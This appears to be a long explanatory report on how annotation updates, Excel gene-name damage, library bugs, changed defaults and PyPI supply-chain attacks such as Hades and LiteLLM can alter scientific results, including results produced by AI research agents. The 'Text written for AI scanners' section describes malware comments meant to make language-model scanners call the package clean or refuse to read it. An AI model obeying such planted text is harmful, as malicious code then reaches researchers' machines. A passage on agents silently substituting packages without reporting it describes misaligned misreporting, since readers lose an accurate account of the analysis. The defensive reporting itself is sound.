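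Updating many labels at once can change which biological pathways appear most significant. *Re-Annotation Is an Essential Step in Systems Biology Modeling* compared the original labels of a microarray, a chip that measures gene activity with fixed probes, with a revised set. Only two of the ten most significant pathways were the same under both sets. The revised labels also matched about five times as large a share of the genes in the top pathways, so many of the old results were based on only a few recognised genes.

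### Gene names turned into dates

Spreadsheets can damage correct identifiers. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) describe how Microsoft Excel changes the gene name SEPT2 to "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar" by default. It also turns the identifier 2310009E13 into a number in scientific notation. Researchers had reported the problem in 2004, but Ziemann and colleagues still found such errors in 704 (19.6%) of 3,597 papers that had gene lists in Excel files.

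The paper received a lot of attention, so Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, checked whether the errors had become less common. They searched a wider range of journals and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9%. Their software also recognised dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, so the higher figure does not mean that the problem had grown. In their data, the rate stayed at about 30% from 2014 to 2020.

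Language settings also cause errors. The gene AGO2 became "Aug-02" in a few files, probably because "ago" is short for August in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

Often nobody can recover the original name from the damaged one. For instance, "Mar-01" may have been MARCH1 or MARC1, which are different genes. *Gene Updater* presents a tool for repairing these files and reports that it corrected 78.6% of the damaged files in a test. The tool failed on files that contained "Mar-01" or "Mar-02" and had no other information about the gene.

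The naming committee responded by renaming 27 human genes. For example, MARCH1 is now MARCHF1. This protects new files if their authors use the new names, but it adds 27 mismatches between old files and new ones. After the change, *Gene Updater* still found date-related errors in 28 of the 81 files with gene names that it examined from June 2022. In 2023, Microsoft added a setting that turns the conversion off.

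Some researchers argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, which seems plausible when the damage happens after the analysis, while a table is being prepared for publication. The damage matters more to anyone who reuses the table. Agents should introduce fewer of these errors than people do, because agents usually work in Python or R, which do not turn gene names into dates. But an agent that collects gene lists from published papers will also collect the damaged names, and a script that matches names exactly will drop them.

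### Ensembl or RefSeq?

Two annotation files can both be current and correctly formatted but disagree about where genes begin and end. Zhao and Zhang measured the effect on gene counts with RNA from 16 human tissues. They used the same fragments and genome with both annotations, Ensembl and RefSeq, and compared the counts for 21,958 genes that appear in both.

On average, 20% of the genes had no fragments under either file, and only 16.3% had identical nonzero counts. For 28.1% the counts differed by at least 5%, and for 9.3%, or about 2,000 genes, they differed by at least 50%. The comparison between heart and liver also changed, with some genes appearing far more active in one organ under one file but equally active in both organs under the other. Zhao and Zhang had only one sample per organ, so they could not test how many of these differences would be statistically significant.

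The gene PIK3CA received 1,094 fragments from the liver sample under Ensembl and 492 under RefSeq, mainly because Ensembl's version of its last exon was 6,000 letters long and RefSeq's was 616. The fragments covered the longer version, so Ensembl's version was probably correct in this case. The counts for two overlapping genes, MTPN and LUZP6, differed for another reason. RefSeq gave them the same RNA, so the software split the fragments equally and assigned 1,908 to each gene. Ensembl listed LUZP6 as a short stretch inside MTPN, and the software then assigned 2,618 fragments to MTPN and none to LUZP6.

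These comparisons show disagreement, but not which file is more accurate overall. Chisanga, Liao and Shi (2022), in *Impact of gene annotation choice on the quantification of RNA-seq data*, tested this with samples for which they had independent evidence. They compared an Ensembl file from 2020 with RefSeq files from 2015 and 2020. One check used laboratory measurements of more than 800 individual genes. Another used two RNA samples, A and B, that another project had mixed in known proportions. Mixture C was three parts A to one part B, and mixture D was the reverse. If a gene is eight times as active in A as in B, its activity in C relative to D should be:

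(3 × 8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 3) ≈ 2.3

The counts made with the 2015 RefSeq file were closest to the expected values in almost every comparison, and those made with Ensembl were generally the furthest off. Chisanga and colleagues suspect that the newer files contain errors from automated sequencing data. The newer files also list more overlapping genes, and the counting program discards a fragment that could belong to either of two genes. The old file is the default in Rsubread, a program that Liao and Shi help develop, so a test by another group would be valuable. Still, the result suggests that the latest release may not be the most accurate.

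Hamaguchi, Zeng and Hamada (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Impact of human gene annotations on RNA-seq differential expression analysis*, using simulated data for which they knew the correct answer. They cut the RNA sequences in GENCODE's file into 100-letter pieces and tried to match each piece to its source. On average, only 44% of the matches were to the right RNA, because many of the listed RNAs share long stretches of sequence. Analysis programs were generally worse at detecting real differences in activity for the RNAs that were hardest to tell apart. A longer file can therefore make results less accurate even if every entry is correct.

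Studies of inherited disease also have to choose an annotation file. *From SNPs to Pathways*, a preprint by Queme, Muruganujan and colleagues (2026), matched 40 million single-letter DNA differences between people to the proteins they might affect. Ensembl and RefSeq gave identical proteins for only 56.2% of these differences. The figure was 73.8% within genes and 25.2% between genes, where the match often relies on a guess about which nearby gene a difference affects.

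Queme and colleagues then used 204 differences associated with colorectal cancer to look for affected pathways. Cadherin signalling was significant in two of the three programs with RefSeq but in none with Ensembl, while TGF-beta signalling was significant in every combination of program and file. They suggest combining the results from all programs and both files. This makes researchers less likely to miss a real link, but it also keeps the false links from every source. Their measure of completeness does not count false links, so the combined results score 100% by definition.

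An agent's work may not show which annotation file it depends on. In the dexamethasone case described earlier, the agent started from a finished table with 63,677 genes. According to Zhao and Zhang, Ensembl release 74 has exactly 63,677 gene entries, only 22,810 of them protein-coding. Someone probably made the table with that release, or one very close to it, so a current agent's analysis depended on an annotation file more than ten years old.

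### How a pathway can disappear

The last step of the running example tests whether the genes that differ between the two tissues are concentrated in a particular pathway, a group of genes that work together. Suppose that 400 of 20,000 genes differ, and that 6 of them belong to a pathway for which the file lists 100 genes. Because 2% of all genes differ, about 2 of the pathway's 100 genes would be expected to differ by chance alone.

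The *p*-value is the probability of finding at least 6 by chance. When the expected number is 2, a standard approximation gives:

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

The exact method, the hypergeometric test, gives a p-value of 0.015. Broad Institute's *Significant over-representation of pathway gene sets for a given gene list* (2016) uses this test for such overlaps. Both values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

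Suppose that curators then add 50 genes to the pathway and none of them is among the 400. The overlap is still 6, but chance alone would now produce about 3, so *p* rises to about 0.08. The pathway is no longer significant, although the tissue data are the same. If one of the added genes had been among the 400, the overlap would be 7 and *p* would be about 0.03.

The total number of genes also affects the result. GENCODE's 2019 file lists about 60,000 genes, many of which do not code for proteins. If an agent uses 60,000 as the total and leaves the other numbers in the original example unchanged, chance would produce only 0.7 genes in the pathway, and *p* falls below 0.0001. The pathway looks far more convincing only because the agent added thousands of genes that were never likely to belong to it.

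In practice, researchers test hundreds of pathways at once and need a stricter threshold than 0.05. The result of 0.017 would often fail that stricter threshold, but whatever the threshold, a small update can move nearby results across it.

### Real gene sets that changed

*Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case in influenza data. Scientists have known since 1981 that infected people produce interferon-gamma, a protein that activates part of the immune system. Tomczak and colleagues compared 967 genes whose activity changes during influenza with yearly versions of the Gene Ontology, the gene-set database in the running example.

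Until 2011, the database listed 15 genes under "response to interferon-gamma", and 2 of them were among the 967. The 2012 version listed 87, and the term became significant for the first time. A researcher who ran this analysis in 2011 would have missed one of the best-known responses to the virus. Tomczak and colleagues think the new entries came from the extra research that followed the 2009 influenza pandemic.

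They repeated the comparison for gene lists from 104 disease analyses. They measured agreement between two sets of results by dividing the number of terms that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either, so 1 means identical results and 0 means no terms in common. With gene labels from 2010 or earlier, the typical agreement with the 2015 results was 0.1 or less. This does not prove that the 2015 results were right. In 2015, 16% of human protein-coding genes still had 58% of the labels, and a third had none, so analyses using the database were much better at detecting processes that scientists had already studied closely.

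Many researchers used old versions unnecessarily. In a 2015 survey of about 3,900 publications, Wadi and colleagues found that 67% cited outdated software, according to the summary quoted by pld in the Biostars forum post *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis*. The outdated software found only 26% of the processes and pathways that current resources identified. For genes often mutated in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, analysis using gene labels from 2010 missed about three-quarters of the results found with those from 2016. These figures measure missed findings and do not show how many published findings were false.

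DAVID, a website for analysing gene lists, has since become more current. Its developers released a version with a completely rebuilt database in May 2016 (forum thread *Finally the much awaited DAVID update has taken place*), and they have updated the database every quarter since January 2021.

Regular updates make an analysis less likely to use old gene sets, but the same gene list can then give different results a few months apart. The Molecular Ecologist's *Poorly updated databases will affect your results* (2016) recommends recording every version and download date. It also describes downloading the latest gene labels and rerunning everything once an analysis is otherwise final, which would reveal a pathway that depends on the older file.

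## How do bugs and version changes in analysis libraries alter results?

Even with sound data and the right annotation file, an agent can get a wrong answer from the code that processes them. The code may have a bug, or it may work as documented but give a different answer from an earlier release.

### Files in the wrong order

Chemists often work out a molecule's structure with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which measures a number called the chemical shift for individual atoms. The shift depends on an atom's surroundings, so chemists can calculate the expected shifts for each candidate structure and see which candidate best fits the measurements. In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts that handle part of this calculation.

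A flexible molecule switches between several shapes, or conformers, and the measured shift is an average over all of them. For each conformer, a quantum-chemistry program writes one file with its energy and another with its NMR data. The script then does the following:

1. It lists the files in the folder.
2. It reads the energies in the order of the list and turns each one into a weight, because molecules spend more time in low-energy shapes.
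3. It reads the shifts in the order of the list.
4. It multiplies the first conformer's shifts by the first weight, the second conformer's by the second weight, and so on, and adds up the results.

The last step is correct only if the energy files and the NMR files list the conformers in the same order. The original scripts did not sort the files. They used Python's "glob" module, which returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies, as Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* explains. The two sets of files came out in matching order on only some systems.

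A small example shows what a mismatch does. In the script, Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py*, a conformer whose energy is *E* above the lowest one gets a weight of e^(−*E*/*RT*), where *RT* is about 0.592 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. Suppose that a molecule has two conformers, A and B, and that B's energy is 1 kilocalorie per mole higher. The weights are then 1 and 0.185, so the molecule spends 84.4% of its time as A and 15.6% as B. If a carbon atom has a shift of 170 parts per million (ppm) in A and 174 in B, the averages are:

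Correct pairing: 0.844 × 170 + 0.156 × 174 ≈ 170.6

Swapped pairing: 0.844 × 174 + 0.156 × 170 ≈ 173.4

Both are perfectly ordinary values for a carbon atom, so nothing about the wrong one would make a chemist suspicious.

In 2019, Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi, was checking another group's calculations for compounds from a cyanobacterium. His values did not match theirs, and the students then noticed that the answer depended on whose computer they used, according to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*. Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019) reported the flaw in *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D*, their paper on the compounds. For the same input, the calculation scripts gave the correct value, 173.2, on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, but 172.7 on macOS Mojave and 172.4 on the Linux system Ubuntu 16.

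An error of 0.8 ppm is small, but each of these compounds has eight possible spatial arrangements that are barely distinguishable by NMR, as Chemistry World notes. Errors could be larger for other molecules, because the scripts can pair any conformer's energy with the chemical shifts of any other.

The number of incorrect papers is hard to determine. By October 2019, 158 studies had cited the 2014 protocol, and the senior researcher, Philip Williams, put the number possibly affected at 150 to 160. That is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because some of those studies cited the protocol without running its scripts, including one by a chemist whom Vice contacted. Authors also rarely name their operating system, so readers usually cannot tell whether the bug affected a paper's values.

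The repair took one line that sorts the files. Luo and his supervisor Rui Sun also added a check that compares the conformer numbers in the file names and stops the program if they do not match. The check seems more valuable, because it makes a silent error visible. Willoughby said that operating systems had sorted the files properly six years earlier, when he wrote the scripts. If so, tests on his own computer would have given the right answer. ChemistryViews adds that the order on Linux can depend on the system's configuration. This matters for AI agents, which often run their code in Linux containers.

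### False positives in brain scans

The chemistry scripts had a clear mistake and a clear fix, but the best-known software problem in brain imaging came mainly from a statistical assumption that the programs' developers had made deliberately.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are active. Analysis software divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one. With so many tests, some voxels will look active by chance, so researchers often look for clusters instead. The researcher sets a threshold for single voxels, such as p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, and the software joins neighbouring voxels that pass it. It then estimates whether each cluster is larger than chance would produce. If the method works, only 5% of studies with no real effect should report any cluster.

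In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the three most common fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. They analysed random groups of these people as if they had been performing a task, so every "activation" the software found was false. They ran 1,000 analyses for each of 192 combinations of settings, and did this with three ways of setting thresholds and five tools from the three packages, for a total of 2,880,000 analyses (RealKM, 2017).

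The Register (2016) reported that the false-positive rate reached 70% in the worst cases. The rate depended heavily on the first threshold. It was often 50% or more at p = 0.01 and much closer to 5%, though almost always above it, at p = 0.001. According to BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable*, few studies use the settings that produced 70%, and 10 to 20% was more typical for the common test of which regions a task activates. *Cluster failure* also reports that methods that test single voxels without forming clusters kept their error rates below 5%.

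The cluster methods failed because noise in real scans stays correlated over longer distances than their formulas assume, and because its smoothness varies across the brain, which the formulas do not allow for. Chance therefore produces larger clusters than the software predicts. A permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to measure how large chance clusters are, gave nearly correct error rates in most cases.

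The team also found a bug in 3dClustSim, an AFNI program that had given wrong results for 15 years before its developers fixed it in May 2015. News reports often confused this bug with the main finding, but a bug in one AFNI program cannot explain inflated error rates in SPM and FSL. Updating AFNI removed the bug but did not fix the statistical problem.

Some specialists thought the paper made too much of a known weakness. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that the method fails only with a loose first threshold, as the underlying theory predicts. This is a fair account of the failure, but the results of studies that used a loose threshold remain in doubt. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans. Eklund and colleagues had used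 the default of 2 × 2 × 2 millimetres.

### From 40,000 studies to 3,500

*Cluster failure* originally said that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, which was roughly the size of the whole field. Thomas Nichols, one of the authors, soon regretted the number and made a rough estimate of his own, which he published on the NISOx blog in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He multiplied the 40,000 papers by the share that contained original data (80%), the share of those that corrected for multiple tests (59%), the share of those that used clusters (79%), and the share of those with a first threshold of 0.01 or looser (24%):

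40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

Nichols rounded this to about 3,500 papers. Without the last step, the calculation gives about 15,000 papers that used clusters with any threshold. The shares come from small samples of the literature, so they are uncertain. The 3,500 papers are not necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would remain significant under a stricter test. He also estimated that about 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests at all, which is arguably a bigger problem and is unrelated to faulty software.

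The journal at first declined to publish an erratum, on the grounds that it corrected an interpretation rather than a fact, but later agreed. *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016) replaced the sentence about 40,000 studies with one about "a number of fMRI studies".

In the data behind the 24%, 53 of the 68 studies that used FSL had a first threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with only 28 of the 298 that used SPM. Many researchers probably kept the setting that their program or its tutorials suggested, and this setting then largely determined their risk of a false positive. Scientific reasons are unlikely to explain so large a difference between FSL and SPM users.

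### Two standard tools, one dataset

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity, as in the running example, but separately for each cell. Most researchers analyse the results with Seurat, a package for the programming language R, or Scanpy, a package for Python. Many choose based on the language they know, assuming the two packages do much the same thing.

Rich, Moses and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*. They gave both packages the same table of gene counts from about 10,000 blood cells and ran the standard steps with default settings. They then matched the settings and the input to each step as closely as the packages allowed. They scored the overlap between sets of genes or cells from 0 to 1, using the same method as Tomczak and colleagues used for the Gene Ontology. They compared clusters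 of cells using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Step | Agreement with default settings | Agreement after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out poor-quality cells and rare genes | Identical | Identical |
| Choosing the genes that vary most between cells | 0.22 | Identical |
| Finding each cell's most similar neighbours | 0.11 | 0.27 |
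| Grouping the cells into clusters | 0.53 | 0.85 with one algorithm, identical with another |
| Finding significant marker genes, which distinguish the clusters | 0.62 | 0.99 |

With default settings, Seurat found about 50% more significant marker genes than Scanpy. Even when both packages used the same clusters, 20% of the results were significant at the 0.05 threshold in one package but not the other. For 4,109 of 135,185 results, Scanpy reported a difference in gene activity near +30 or −30 on a logarithmic scale, where Seurat reported almost none. If each step on the scale means a doubling, 30 steps mean a billionfold difference. No biologist would take that literally, but a script that ranks genes by this number would put them at the top.

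To gauge the disagreement, Rich and colleagues discarded part of the data and reran each package. Switching packages changed the results about as much as discarding more than 95% of the sequencing reads or more than 80% of the cells. Random variation was too small to explain most of the difference. For example, rerunning the clustering with a different random starting point gave an agreement score of 0.96, compared with 0.85 between the two packages.

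The comparison used one dataset and had no correct answer to measure against, so it cannot be used to decide which package is better. Most of the differences have ordinary causes. For instance, Seurat adjusts for multiple tests with a stricter method than Scanpy, and it removes genes with small differences in expression before testing. A careful user who knew that these settings differ could match many of them.

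### When a default changes

Two releases of the same package can also give different results. Rich and colleagues found sizeable differences in marker genes between versions 4 and 5 of Seurat, and between versions 1.4 and 1.9 of Scanpy. They also compared two versions of Cell Ranger, which produces the table of counts. Version 7 includes introns (the stretches that a cell cuts out of its RNA) by default and version 6 does not, which changed the results at every later step.

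Sometimes a setting keeps its value but changes its meaning. Seurat reports how much a gene's activity differs between groups of cells as a logarithm. Version 3 used natural logarithms and version 4 uses base 2. Suppose that a script keeps only genes with a difference of at least 0.25:

Version 3: e^0.25 ≈ 1.28, so the gene must be at least 28% more active

Version 4: 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19, so the gene must be at least 19% more active

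After the update, this script includes genes with smaller differences, even though its author set the threshold explicitly. In version 5, the developers also lowered the default threshold to 0.1, which corresponds to a difference of about 7%.

A changed default is harder to deal with than a bug. Once Luo and Sun fixed the file order, everybody agreed on which chemical shift was right, and chemists could recalculate their values. Neither of Cell Ranger's defaults is wrong, because biologists have not agreed on whether to count introns, so the developers have nothing to retract. They mention the change in the release notes, and the laboratory has to work out whether it affects an earlier result. An agent comparing this year's data with last year's might report a biological difference that comes only from the new default.

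### The same script on a different day

If a script lists a package without a version number, the installer normally fetches the newest compatible release. A laboratory that installs the package and runs the script in March and again in October can therefore run different code, even if the script hasn't changed. Researchers can prevent this by pinning dependencies, which means specifying their exact versions.

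Pinning only the main package is not enough, because the versions of its dependencies can still change. Rich and colleagues had this problem when they installed an old version of Scanpy, 1.4.6. Many of its dependencies had no upper version limit, so the installer could fetch releases from years later that no longer worked with it. They had to find compatible versions by hand. One function seemed to need version 0.5.0 or later of the umap-learn package, while another seemed to need 0.4.6 or earlier.

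Such conflicts waste time, but they produce error messages. An update that changes results without causing an error is more dangerous. When Scanpy 1.0 moved to a newer release of scikit-learn, a general machine-learning package, its method for compressing the data into a few main dimensions also changed. Scanpy 1.5 changed the output of this step again, though only slightly. Later steps use this output to group cells.

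### Which versions do AI agents choose?

Language models learn about software from text written before a cutoff date, so the versions they specify tend to be old. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from the programming website Stack Overflow. When the models wrote a list of dependencies alongside the code, they gave a version for 6 to 59% of the packages, depending on the model. When they were asked to put a version next to each import, they did so for 27 to 95%. The versions were typically 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff date.

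Many of the package versions the models chose did not work. Between 20 and 63% of the code samples passed a check that the packages installed and were compatible with the code, and only 6 to 49% passed tests that ran the code. Most failures happened during installation, often because an old release did not support a recent version of Python. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version limits from an outside source helped.

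These failures are easy to notice. All ten models also favoured the same small set of releases, which is more worrying for research because a bug in one of those releases could lead laboratories using different models to the same false finding.

The models in this experiment answered from memory, but an agent can look up the current version, which seems to help a lot in Python. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 programming tasks to two coding agents. Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). For each agent, 30 of the outdated choices involved GitHub Actions, a service for automating software projects. Without those, the rates fall to 10% and 22%. Neither agent chose an outdated Python package in any of the 44 valid runs, mostly because both used an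 installation command that looks up the latest release.

That is good for security, but less so for reproducibility. Sharma and colleagues count a dependency as up to date if its version range allows the latest release, so "pandas, version 2 or later" passes. Because that range doesn't pin pandas to one version, it will install different code next year. Their tool, YUL, blocks any version older than the latest and tells the agent to use the new one. In their example, it replaces NumPy, a numerical package, version 1.26.4 with version 2.5.4. A laboratory trying to repeat an analysis from 2024 would want to keep the versions used at the time.

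Agents sometimes have reasons for choosing an old version. In one run, DeepSeek found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, and chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". In two other runs, it looked up the version in a search index that was out of date, so the lookup did not help.

In established projects, agents mostly work with versions that others have already chosen. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents proposed to public software projects. Agents imported libraries in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, and they usually handled versions well when they did. A research agent that starts each analysis in an empty folder has to choose versions far more often. The study left open whether agents use outdated functions, and its data, like those of Sharma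 and colleagues, come from software development. Agents could do worse with scientific packages that have fewer users and messier dependencies.

A failed installation could also lead to a silent error. An agent that cannot install the requested version of Seurat might try another version, switch to Scanpy, or write its own replacement for the missing function. Any of these could remove the error message, and the comparisons by Rich and colleagues suggest that changing the version or switching to Scanpy could change which genes the agent reports. Unless the write-up mentions the substitution, the reader will assume that the agent used the requested version.

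Updating the agent itself may have a similar effect. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a future experiment, cites evidence that a coding tool tends to choose different libraries after its developers replace the underlying model. If this also holds for scientific packages, an agent given the same request before and after a model update could use different libraries to answer it.

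## What happens when an attacker takes over a scientific software package?

An attacker who can publish a new version of a package can run their own code on every computer that installs it. PyPI does not review releases before making them available, and installers normally fetch the newest version, so a malicious release can reach thousands of machines before anyone examines it.

### How a malicious release reaches users

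Attackers often steal a maintainer's publishing credentials so that they can release malicious code under a name users already trust. That code can then steal credentials from other projects. In March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP used a stolen access token to alter Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically when they build software, so the altered version could collect their credentials. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* reports that malicious code then appeared in a tool from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, in LiteLLM (a library for calling AI models from many providers) on 24 March, and in a package from the communications company Telnyx on 27 March.

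An attacker without stolen credentials can register a package under a name that people might type by mistake. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists rsquests, tlask and rlask, which resemble the popular packages requests and Flask. An attacker can also publish a package that does something useful, such as mailreader, which contains a working email reader and which researchers exposed in December 2026.

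Some malicious code runs during installation, and some runs when a program imports the package. Other compromised releases add a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code runs even in programs that never use the package. This method is especially bad for an AI agent that installs a package for one small step and then runs the whole analysis in the same environment, because every later Python program also runs the malicious code. Removing the package may not stop the code, since the start-up file can remain.

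### The Hades wave

On 7 June 2026, the security company Socket reported 37 malicious files in 19 Python packages (listed in The Hacker News, 2026). Several are research tools, such as dynamo-release, which biologists use to study gene activity in single cells. The attackers sent stolen data to GitHub pages with names and descriptions taken from the Greek underworld, so the campaign became known as Hades.

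Early the next morning, the attackers published malicious versions of six more research packages in under a minute. Ensmallen and embiggen analyse large networks of linked data. The other four mainly help researchers record patients' symptoms and relate them to genes. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) lists two times for each package. The later one appears to be when PyPI quarantined the release, which blocks further installation.

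| Package | Malicious version | Published (UTC) | Apparent quarantine (UTC) | Minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ensmallen | 0.8.101 | 03:10 | 03:33 | 23 |
| embiggen | 0.11.97 | 03:10 | 03:19 | 9 |
| phenopacket-store-toolkit | 0.1.7 | 03:09 | 03:20 | 11 |
| pyphetools | 0.9.120 | 03:10 | 03:15 | 5 |
| gpsea | 0.9.14 | 03:09 | 03:14 | 5 |
| ppkt2synergy | 0.1.1 | 03:09 | 03:12 | 3 |

Python's advisory database, which the public vulnerability service OSV redistributes, confirms the main facts. OSV's *Malicious code in ensmallen (PyPI)* (2026) reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a "phantom" release, which tries to spread and steals more credentials when a program imports it. The entries for embiggen and gpsea give the same account. Raj explains that a phantom release exists on PyPI but has no matching version in the project's public source code. Reading the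 code on GitHub before installing ensmallen would therefore not have revealed the attack.

The code looked for almost any credentials that could give access to other systems, including keys for cloud services and remote computers, tokens for publishing packages, the contents of password managers, and keys for AI coding assistants. It also tried to copy itself to other computers that the victim could log in to. Raj points out that researchers often log in to a shared computing cluster from their own laptops, so one infected laptop could spread the code to the cluster.

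The attackers seem to have stolen some data. Within 20 minutes of the six releases, files of stolen data began arriving in an account they controlled, where 30 repositories appeared in three and a half hours. The files are encrypted, so outsiders can't count the victims. Some of the data could have come from people who installed the packages reported on Sunday.

### Where the accounts of Hades differ

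The security firms disagree about the size of the attack, partly because they were counting during it. StepSecurity lists 29 packages but leaves out phenopacket-store-toolkit. Orca Security lists 26 packages and 37 files, but all 37 files belong to the 19 packages that Socket reported on Sunday, so Orca seems to have added seven packages without adding their files. Socket's second report, on Monday, added 23 files, for a total of 60 files in 37 PyPI packages. It also counted 471 files in the wider campaign, most of them on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. SC Media puts the campaign total at 473.

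Accounts of the attack also disagree about how the malicious code started. According to Raj and Socket, the attackers hid the trigger in a compiled file, whose machine instructions people can't easily read, and left the research packages' Python code looking normal. StepSecurity, however, found the trigger in the Python code. The advisory for pyphetools is itself inconsistent. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026) says that the code runs on import, but it links to a start-up file as evidence, and OSV states in a separate record that the code ran every time Python started.

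Perhaps different packages used different methods, as Socket found across the wider campaign. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a laboratory that searched only readable code would miss a compiled trigger, and a researcher who had installed pyphetools but never imported it might wrongly assume that the malicious code had not run.

Accounts also differ on whether the malware deleted files. StepSecurity describes a background program that erases the victim's home folder if someone cancels a stolen GitHub token. Raj describes a deletion command that runs before the stolen data are sent, whether or not anyone cancels a token. If Raj is right, file loss should have been widespread, but none of the other firms reports that. Still, the threat of deletion alone might make a laboratory hesitate to cancel its tokens, as the attackers presumably intended.

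### Text written for AI scanners

Security companies increasingly use language models to read suspicious code, so the Hades attackers put a long comment at the top of their malicious script. Computers skip comments when they run a program, but a model reading the file would see the comment before the code.

StepSecurity says that the comment told the model to classify the package as clean, but Raj, Socket and the separate OSV record say that it contained fake instructions requesting help with biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers probably hoped that the model would refuse to process the file and never reach the malicious code below the comment.

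None of the firms reports that the trick fooled a scanner, and the speed of the quarantines suggests that it did not work well. Socket notes that ordinary methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the program does, still catch the file. But a research agent that checks a package by asking a model to read its code has the same weakness as a careless scanner.

### Could the code forge its own credentials?

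Raj and StepSecurity both found code in the malware for producing false attestations. An attestation is a signed statement of who built a package, from what source and by what process. If the malware reached a project's automated build system, it could request a genuine signing certificate in the project's name, alter the package, and sign an attestation describing the altered package as a normal build.

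Neither firm shows a package that the attackers published this way. Raj's evidence points to a simpler method for the six research packages, in which the attackers used stolen tokens to upload them directly and bypassed the projects' build systems. Raj advises maintainers to look for forged entries in the public signing log but does not identify any. The code is therefore capable of the forgery, but nobody has demonstrated that it was used in Hades. A different attack later in the year produced a signed malicious release by taking over the build process itself.

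### LiteLLM and Lightning

The March attack on LiteLLM probably reached far more people than the six research packages did. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in the 46 minutes he calculated they were online. However, many downloads come from automated systems, and one laboratory can account for hundreds of them.

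Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and the version requirements of 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Someone installing one of these packages could therefore have installed the malicious code without having heard of LiteLLM.

As with Hades, accounts differ on what triggered the malware. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it ran on installation. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the security company Endor Labs, says that the earlier version ran when a program imported certain parts of the package, and the later one ran whenever any Python program started. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the research firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 company domains.

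Lightning, a library that many researchers use to train neural networks, was compromised next. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that attackers took over its publishing account and released versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on 30 April. The malicious code collected credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. The project's own advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), also describes credential theft but does not mention any change to the models that users were training.

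### A malicious release with a valid signature

Attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM on 21 October, even though its developers had tightened their release process after March. By then, publishing a new version required approval from an account tied to one laptop in the developers' office, and the project signed its container images.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's final account, which replaces its earlier guesses about the cause:

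1. In May, an employee accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation.
3. With that token, the attacker stole those of two more engineers.
4. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release process and point it at a malicious copy of the source code.
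5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step was easier because the company had relaxed the laptop rule that week to publish bug fixes faster. Wang concedes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

The project's own system then built and signed the malicious version. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the official source code for that version was clean. One clue was that the build records named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". Help Net Security reports that the release stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The attacker began testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the theft.

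In this case, the signature correctly identified the system that had made the file, so a laboratory that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the file. It could have caught the problem by comparing the recorded source with the expected name, letter by letter.

### The latest cases

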